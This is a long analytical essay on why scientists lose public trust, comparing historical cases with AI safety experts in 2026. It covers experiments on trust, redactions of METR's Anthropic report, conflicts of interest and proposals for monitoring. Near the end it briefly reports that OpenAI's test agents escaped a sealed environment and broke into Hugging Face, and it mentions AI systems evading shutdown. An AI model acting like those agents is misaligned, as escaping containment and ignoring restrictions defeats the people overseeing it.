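Promising to reform had a clearer benefit. In another part of their study, Altenmüller and colleagues asked 322 people how credible they expected a psychologist's future research to be. The average was 4.31 out of 6 if he planned to adopt reforms such as sharing his data, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. An earlier experiment had found no difference between promising some reforms and promising many. This is slightly worrying, since experts may gain credibility without committing to much, and neither experiment tested what happens when a scientist breaks the promise.

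Altenmüller and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted psychology less after reading about its proposed reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that researchers did not already work that way. In another experiment, a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest and well-meaning but less expert. In the first Altenmüller experiment, the psychologist said that his current knowledge of methods had helped him spot the weaknesses. This implied that he had learned something, which may be why he did not seem less expert.

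These samples were also unusually attentive. The researchers dropped 184 of the 521 people who completed the first experiment, 105 of them for failing questions about what the psychologist had said, whereas real audiences include many people who would fail such questions.

### Ranges, vague doubt and disagreement

Scientists who want to admit uncertainty can give a range, say vaguely that they are unsure, or let the public see them disagree. Giving a range seems to be the safest. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some people saw only a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming. Others also saw a range around it, or a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

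People noticed the uncertainty in the numbers, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. *Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that people ought to be less confident in an uncertain number.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, repeated an earlier test using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a figure as a range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in whoever produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower both, probably because a range shows readers how wrong the figure could be and a vague warning doesn't.

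This suggests that Anthony Fauci could have given his full range of estimates for herd immunity without losing much trust. It doesn't address his worry that a high figure would discourage people, because the experiments measured only trust in numbers and sources, and people can fully trust a number and still be discouraged by it.

Visible disagreement is riskier. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experimental literature in 2020 and found that disagreement among experts usually had bad effects, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, had good effects or none. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, a 2019 article by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and colleagues, suggests that disagreement raises doubts among people who see science as a steady accumulation of facts. It recommends that scientists describe the evidence that changed their minds, which they rarely do. Even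 if individual scientists follow that advice, a profession can't stop its members from contradicting each other, and trying to stop them would make it deserve less trust.

### Policy advice and election endorsements

Scientists can usually recommend policies without losing much credibility. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed Americans a biography of Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. One of the researchers describes the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants thought no worse of Wilson when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. He lost credibility only when he called for more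 nuclear power plants.

The nuclear result has at least two explanations. People may punish scientists for taking a controversial position. As IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* explains, some may also have thought Wilson incompetent because they wrongly believed that nuclear power is a major cause of climate change. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Maibach and colleagues, 2017) reports another experiment, with 2,453 Americans, that compared advice on flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Proposing a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one.

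The finding that Wilson's other posts did no harm is also less certain than it sounds. If the researchers divided their sample evenly, about 200 people saw each post, which is too few to reliably detect a loss smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

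Supporting a candidate damages trust much more. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement and half read about the journal's new visual design.

| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
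|---|---|---|
| Thinks *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Thinks *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Thinks US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Thinks US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The effects are in standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 would take a typical Trump supporter from the middle of the group to about the 20th percentile. The reputation of scientists in general fell much less, to about the 44th or 45th percentile. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data for the Institute for Replication and confirmed the harm to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists in general.

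The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the visual design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Yet Zhang found hardly any sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

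Other experiments also found that experts lose credibility when they take political sides. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes an earlier experiment in which journals' endorsements reduced trust in science, mostly among conservatives. People whose trust fell were also less willing to follow advice on COVID-19, such as wearing a mask. In an online experiment with 3,700 Americans, participants found fictional academics most credible when they showed no political leaning, and credibility fell steadily as the academics' posts became more partisan in either direction.

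Kotcher's and Zhang's experiments can't be strictly compared, partly because Kotcher's used a fictional scientist and Zhang's used a famous journal, and they took place seven years apart. But a plausible explanation for the different results is that readers can see a policy recommendation as part of an expert's job, while half of them will take an endorsement as a sign that the expert is on the other side. Cologna and colleagues found that in most countries, most people want scientists to be more involved in policymaking, which fits this explanation.

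People who distrust experts may still listen to someone from their own party. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of either Trump endorsing the vaccine or a health expert presenting facts about it. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than a control group to say they would get vaccinated rather than that they would not, a result that was only just statistically significant. The expert's video made no detectable difference. An ally like this can increase experts' influence without increasing trust in them.

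### The case against openness

Byron Hyde, a philosopher of science, argues in *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) that openness often reduces trust. People trust an institution more when it reveals good news and less when it reveals bad news, he says, so an institution that wanted only to be trusted would hide its failures or lie about them. Hyde considers this a serious problem and doesn't recommend lying. He blames the idealised belief that scientists never make mistakes, which makes ordinary flaws look like scandals.

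Hyde's argument is philosophical, and the evidence behind it is mixed. In *Political polarization of trust in science*, Hyde (2026) cites research linking the disclosure of American doctors' conflicts of interest to a fall in trust, but also research in which patients took the disclosure as a sign of honesty or expertise and trusted the doctor more. The psychologist in Altenmüller's experiment lost no trust when he revealed bad news about his own study, but a weak study of group size is much less serious than a scandal.

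Another of Hyde's examples is the leak of the climate scientists' emails. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* says that inquiries found no wrongdoing and that some people saw a conspiracy because they lacked context. This is too generous to the scientists, because the Russell review found faults and some people were reacting to those. A leak is also a poor test of openness, because it reveals both the bad news and that someone had kept it private.

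Lying, like the guilty accountant's denial, works only until someone finds out. A more basic objection is that if people trust an institution less after learning something true and relevant about it, their earlier trust was too high. Hyde largely accepts this, and wants schools to teach how science works, including how it gets things wrong and who funds it, so that people start with realistic expectations.

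Critics could reply that education has not prevented polarisation, since highly educated American conservatives are more likely to distrust climate science than less educated ones. Hyde answers that their education taught them facts but not how researchers establish them. That may be right, but he admits there is little evidence for his model. He also relies on Zhang for the claim that liberals trusted science more after the *Nature* endorsement, but the only significant gain among Biden supporters was a small increase in how well informed they thought the journal was.

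### Legislators and long crises

None of these experiments used an AI researcher as the speaker or tested legislators. Legislators have staff who can check a claim, hear from lobbyists and rival experts, and have to answer to a party and to voters. They may also know the expert personally and remember whether earlier advice was good. A few paragraphs about a fictional Dr Wilson can't reproduce these conditions. Even among students, who had no party or voters to consider, what the accountant said affected their opinion of her much more than their decision to hire her.

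The experiments also measured trust within minutes of a single message, with nobody arguing back. In a crisis that lasts years, people hear from many experts, and opponents repeat the worst quotations long after the experts have corrected them. The effects of repeated messages could add up, or people could get used to the messages. In Zhang's results, Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had done so, which is weak evidence that later endorsements would do less damage than the first.

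Researchers could fill part of this gap with field experiments. Political scientists have already run some on legislators by randomly choosing which offices receive a briefing, and they could also vary how the briefing expresses doubt. Researchers can't randomly assign long crises such as pandemics, so the main evidence on those will still come from history.

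## Which of these causes of lost credibility does AI safety share?

AI safety experts clearly share three of the seven causes: withheld evidence, conflicts of interest and an open split. They have not yet had a credibility crisis like those above, and no major poll seems to have measured their credibility well enough to show whether one has begun.

### Where AI safety experts stand in late 2026

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from late September in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

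This doesn't show that people believe AI safety experts. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Someone like him can want AI to slow down without having heard of any AI safety researchers.

Many more people heard from these researchers in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the safety work fake.

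Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Congress reacted within days. One House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to hear from three people worried about AI, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Fourteen months earlier, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) had described policymakers as inclined to dismiss such concerns as overblown.

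The experts had less influence on the executive branch. President Trump largely dismissed the warnings, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), and he opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage. Pentagon officials also dismissed talk of extinction, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

Some prominent critics worry about AI but don't believe these experts. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think. But he says these people know little about how the world works outside their field, and that he has never seen any of them explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone.

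In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith but says Hubinger's number "seems plucked out of thin air". He wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, so a pollster would probably count him as concerned about AI, though he thinks working in the industry makes someone a less reliable guide to it.

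### The seven causes compared

| Cause | Closest earlier case | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Failed forecast | Ehrlich's famines | Partial |
| Gap between private and public statements | The virologists' messages about the origin of COVID-19 | Partial |
| Withheld evidence | The Climatic Research Unit's weather station data | Strong |
| Policy overreach | *One World or None* | Partial |
| Conflict of interest | The lead virologist's grant application to Fauci's institute | Strong |
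| Open split among experts | The seismologists at Geneva in 1959 | Strong |
| Party alignment | Trust in the CDC | Weak so far |

### Failed forecast: warnings with short dates

Like Ehrlich, Coxon put a date on the warning, in this case the end of the decade. Critics already treat such warnings as failures. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) lists earlier alarms about lost jobs and loss of control and says that none has come to pass. CSIS had already put AI on its list of imaginary catastrophes.

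Hubinger's estimate is harder to refute than Ehrlich's forecast, because he thinks humanity will most likely survive. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. If that were exactly right, humanity would still have a 96% chance of surviving through 2030, and if it did, most people would conclude that the experts had been wrong.

Ten safe years should change a careful person's mind only slightly. Suppose she initially thinks the risk over those years is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If everyone is still alive at the end, she should lower her probability for the 10% view from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. Few people will do this calculation, and a television interview that includes the words "end of the decade" will be easy to replay in 2031.

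Forecasts about AI's progress can fail sooner, and some AI safety experts have underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30% this year. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

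Some sceptics did worse. In July 2025 Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research at the level of an ordinary human technician. But people who are right about the pace of AI aren't necessarily right about extinction, just as the physicists' good guess about the Soviet bomb didn't prove that the world needed a single government.

The match is partial because the dates are still ahead.

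### Private fears and public statements

In the thread announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, they acted much like the virologists, who published a more confident view than the one in their messages. The evidence so far is mainly Coxon's account. Hubinger's reply supports him but also shows that a senior employee can state the fear publicly.

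A smaller gap between public and private statements is on record. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version of the document, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

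The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the doubt about it, which mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

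Sceptics searched the climate emails for signs that scientists privately thought the danger was smaller than they claimed. In both AI examples, insiders were more worried in private than in public. That makes it harder to accuse them of inventing the danger to sell a product, but easier to accuse their companies of hiding it. AI safety shares this cause only in part, but leaked messages or a congressional subpoena could quickly make the match closer.

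### The redacted evidence

METR's November study is the clearest case of withheld evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They thought the speed-up could be as low as a factor of 1.3 or as high as a factor of 3.

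Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The remaining evidence is suggestive but weak. On the main public measure, an index that combines many test scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

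A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The Climatic Research Unit's refusals hindered checking less, since the Russell review could reproduce the warming trend from public data. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can run a similar check here, and the missing data may affect the answer. Mowshowitz shows that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden jump in ability and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration is clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included.

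Anthropic has a better reason for withholding information than the climate scientists had, though. Phil Jones withheld data partly because he disliked the people asking for it. If the danger is that AI research is going too fast, publishing advice on how to speed it up would add to that danger. METR was also free to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

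White gave two reasons for the redactions, the risk of accelerating other developers and commercial sensitivity. Both can apply to the same information, and outsiders can't tell which one decided any particular deletion. This cause of lost credibility applies strongly to AI safety.

### Extinction percentages and calls for a pause

*One World or None* went beyond physics when it told governments how to avoid a nuclear war. Marcus complains that AI researchers similarly go beyond their field, because they know how to train a model but not how wars work. Critics usually target the percentages instead.

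*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, argues that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid strikes and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has comparable data or a tested theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement.

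Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

A good record on ordinary questions can't settle who is right. In the essay's example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

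Defenders can reply that a minister who refuses to use a number still has to decide how seriously to take the danger. If she does nothing, she is acting as though the risk were very small, and she has no better evidence for that than there is for the number. A number is also more precise than "serious risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 50%.

A badly supported percentage is a claim about what will happen, not about what risk is acceptable, so it isn't policy overreach in the sense used here. It becomes overreach when someone says that it makes a pause necessary. Two people who both believe the risk is 3% can disagree about a pause if one of them has a sick child who might benefit from faster medical research.

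Some of the best-known warnings avoided this mistake. The open letter of March 2023, which called on companies to pause their largest experiments, asked whether society "should" risk losing control of civilisation, which is openly a question of values. Hubinger called his figure a personal view. Coxon's objection was that companies were making the decision alone, not that science had already settled it.

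Politicians and journalists were less careful than the experts. Ball describes Senator Sanders telling the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves talk of extinction. AI safety shares this cause only in part, since the experts who gave these warnings usually labelled their opinions as opinions, but their numbers often reached the public without those labels.

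### Pay and shares

Andersen, the lead virologist, had a grant proposal under review at an institute with an interest in his subject. The financial stakes in AI are far larger. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). In August, Techdirt listed a *Financial Times* headline about investors betting on a $2 trillion valuation. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million.

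Critics mostly suspect that alarm is good for business. Jones writes that when he hears of a new catastrophe he can't tell whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". He also suspects companies of wanting regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has mainly made the companies richer, because investors hear that the technology is powerful. Ten days after Coxon resigned, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reported growing doubts in Congress about the industry's motives.

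The opposite suspicion is just as reasonable, because a company that wants to sell its models or its shares has a motive to call the models safe. An employee who owns shares is therefore open to suspicion whether she says the models are dangerous or safe.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the warnings are marketing. Coxon left the industry altogether, and even Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical. But sincere people can still be biased. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that people in the industry have come to believe their own story about having a special genius that makes their products so dangerous.

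Experts outside the companies have weaker conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it used free access to the company's models and could see only what the company allowed. METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, before that study, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey the report relied on.

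Critics of AI safety can have conflicts of interest too. The Brookings article that advised policymakers to prioritize other AI risks disclosed that Meta, which develops AI, donates to Brookings, and added that donations had not influenced the findings. A reader who discounts Hubinger because of his employer should discount the article somewhat too.

A financial interest gives people a reason not to accept a warning on trust, even though it doesn't make the warning false. The British survey mentioned earlier found that people trust scientists at private companies less than those in government. This cause applies strongly to AI safety, and no earlier group in this comparison had so much personal money at stake.

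### Two camps of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of opinion. Respondents in one cluster see future AI as a controllable tool, while those in the other see it as an agent that may resist control.

| Statement | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
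| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |

The camps overlap more than their names suggest. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people overstate it. These two views are consistent, though television rarely presents them together.

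The survey is small and may not be representative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Only around ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and many of those came from a fellowship programme he belonged to. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so opinion may have shifted.

The safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the others with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The respondents divided partly by job, as the scientists at Geneva in 1959 divided by nationality.

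Field's explanation is that many AI experts don't know the arguments. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as their own survival. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or only worried people may bother to learn them, and we can't tell which from a single survey. The safety researchers knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods.

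Leading AI researchers disagree too. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk at effectively zero. Climate scientists were not this divided over whether the world was warming. Journalists who want to stage a debate can easily find eminent AI researchers for both sides, so this cause applies strongly to AI safety.

### Party alignment

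Attitudes to AI differ less by party than attitudes to climate science or the CDC do. Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on whether AI is moving too fast, but about 54 points apart on whether people are the main cause of global warming. Similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. Labow also reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, more than trust either one.

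There are signs that this could change. Trump clearly opposes slowing AI down, and Sanders has become one of the most visible supporters of the warnings. Marcus saw people on the right spreading false claims about Coxon's career and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Experts can't prevent attacks like these by behaving well.

AI safety shares this cause only weakly so far. That could change quickly, since Republicans' confidence in the scientific community halved in four years once their leaders had turned against the experts. The figures on AI also measure concern about AI rather than trust in the experts, and that trust may already be more partisan than the concern is.

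### Is Anthropic the new Oppenheimer?

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any limits. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026), which is openly hostile to the government's case, argues that officials went far beyond what the law allows.

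The government used a security procedure against Anthropic, as it had against Oppenheimer, after each had resisted a military policy. The formal question in both cases was whether officials could trust the person or company, but the dispute had begun over weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in federal court, where its right to free speech was at issue.

Other companies could also draw a lesson, as other government advisers could in 1954. In March, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on particular military operations, according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

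But Oppenheimer was an adviser whose clearance gave him access to the secrets he advised on. Anthropic is a supplier, and the dispute was about what a customer could do with its product. The government did not argue that the company's warnings about AI were false or that its researchers were dishonest. Oppenheimer permanently lost his influence inside the government, whereas Anthropic could sue and went on to prepare one of the largest share sales in history.

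A later episode fits the comparison even less well. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) attributes this to a six-year-old political grudge. If that is right, the experts' conduct had little to do with the decision.

The designation shows that a government can punish an AI company for setting limits. There is no evidence that it made the public or Congress less willing to believe AI safety experts, and Congress gave them far more attention six months later.

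### Where the comparison breaks down

Most Americans had high confidence in the CDC when the pandemic began. AI safety experts have never had that kind of authority, so their problem may be failing to gain trust rather than losing it. They have fewer past mistakes to explain, but people are also less likely to forgive a new one because of past good service.

The danger also has no precedent. Climate scientists could compare their projections with thermometer readings, and epidemiologists could count deaths, but nobody can build a record of correct extinction forecasts. Critics conclude that the experts have no special knowledge, while defenders answer that a society that waits for the first example may not survive to learn from it. Both points are fair, so trust will have to rest on how well experts handle smaller questions whose answers can be checked against events.

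Many of the people warning about AI also build it. Franck's group also warned about a technology they had helped build, the atomic bomb, but they had no financial stake in it. Insiders know things that outsiders can't, such as how fast unreleased models are improving. Ball objects to journalists assuming that the builders must know best. Marcus is right to separate what Coxon could witness, such as his colleagues' fears, from what he could only guess, such as whether humanity will survive.

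Finally, evidence about AI arrives quickly, while Simon and Ehrlich had to wait ten years to settle their bet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in what was meant to be a sealed environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR has since published an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

AI safety experts had long warned that agents might ignore restrictions to reach a goal, so the incident counts in their favour. But Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes it to poor security at OpenAI. She points out that the company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet.

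Both accounts can be true, since the agents did something nobody had asked for and a careless company made it possible. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to this break-in. The break-in was good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their agents, but his example left out most of the steps between a hacked website and extinction.

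## Which responses could AI safety experts adopt?

Some of the best-supported responses take little effort. Experts can give ranges instead of single figures, say which of their claims are opinions about policy, and publish forecasts that events can prove wrong. Joint assessments, shared tests and outside inspection need companies or governments to cooperate, and there is less evidence that they win trust.

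### Joint assessment by governments and scientists

AI safety already has a rough counterpart to the IPCC. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments set up a regular review, led by the Canadian pioneer of modern AI Yoshua Bengio, of what AI can do and what harm it might cause. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Two well-known sceptics at Princeton took part, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as an adviser. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the pair as saying that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful".

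Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, though scientists can veto wording that misstates the research. In the AI review, the governments' nominees only comment on drafts, and the writers decide the final text. This protects the writers from political pressure, but governments have not committed themselves to the findings. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

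The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 scientists according to Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, and its next report will inform a meeting in May 2027. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than it looks. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment recommended some coordination between the two efforts but warned that too much could slow or compromise the one independent of the UN.

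A yearly review is slow for this subject. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. By late November, Vitalik Buterin (2026) wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* that "we are proving the Riemann Hypothesis", one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Bengio's team has helped by publishing a shorter update between editions.

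Critics also object that consensus blurs disagreement. Bengio's team has mostly avoided this. Knott's lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, quote the first edition's experts as saying that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Computer Weekly reports that the second edition records a dispute about how much AI will change the labour market. But in a hostile blog post, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, flyingpenguin accuses the UN panel of repeating a company's claim about its model's hacking ability without mentioning that others had disputed it.

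### Could a conference produce consensus?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that Bengio's review gathers evidence but that nobody is trying to bring AI researchers to agreement. He wants this job to go to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests three inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers on points of agreement, and public debates with surveys before and after.

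His first topics are narrow. They include which tests of AI models are reliable enough to cite in a law, and whether laws should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An American executive order set such a threshold at 10²⁶ operations. AI researchers know more about these questions than anyone else, and few voters have party loyalties at stake in them.

Bommasani concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus has a drawback. IPCC authors can agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so they may play down extreme outcomes. That would be a bigger problem for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If half of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and half put it at 20%, a consensus figure of 10% would match nobody's view. The panel should publish both figures and the reasons for each.

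NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could handle this, but those rules were designed for reviewing papers. NeurIPS would need stricter rules if it advised governments on how to regulate its own sponsors.

### Testing before treaties

The seismologists at Geneva argued about decoupling and earthquake counts after their governments had taken positions on a test ban. Limits on AI could face the same problem. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check the declarations. Opponents could block it by describing one way to cheat after another.

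Daley proposes testing the monitoring first. Both sides would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for. The testers would disclose their funding, give confidence intervals, and let an independent group repeat the work. A panel with security clearance could handle the sensitive parts, keeping its methods secret but publishing its conclusions and range of uncertainty. When someone later proposed a new way to cheat, negotiators could ask whether it worked in a test.

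The tests could begin without a treaty, as unofficial exercises among companies, chip makers and scientists. The Group of Scientific Experts is an encouraging precedent, but its work took two decades. Daley wants short cycles with frequent revision because AI changes so quickly.

He also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Inspectors who read a data centre's power use to check that no run exceeds the limit can also learn how often the company starts a new model and how reliable its chips are. Better analysis extracts more of these secrets from the same data, so the country under inspection shares less. The other country then becomes less certain that nobody is cheating, its politicians demand more access, and the fear of spying grows again. Daley proposes designing monitors that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, but he admits that nobody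 knows whether this can work against a determined state.

Staffing an inspectorate would be difficult too. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* notes that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that paid ordinary public salaries would keep losing its best people to the companies it inspects.

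### Working with critics

Berkeley Earth's check of the temperature record was persuasive because a critic ran it. The nearest equivalent in AI is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the study, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments.

Hardly any participants changed their estimates much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer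 to close only about 5% of the gap.

The study did clarify that much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. This finding is useful to a government, because a sceptic who expects trouble in 200 years may still support research into controlling AI.

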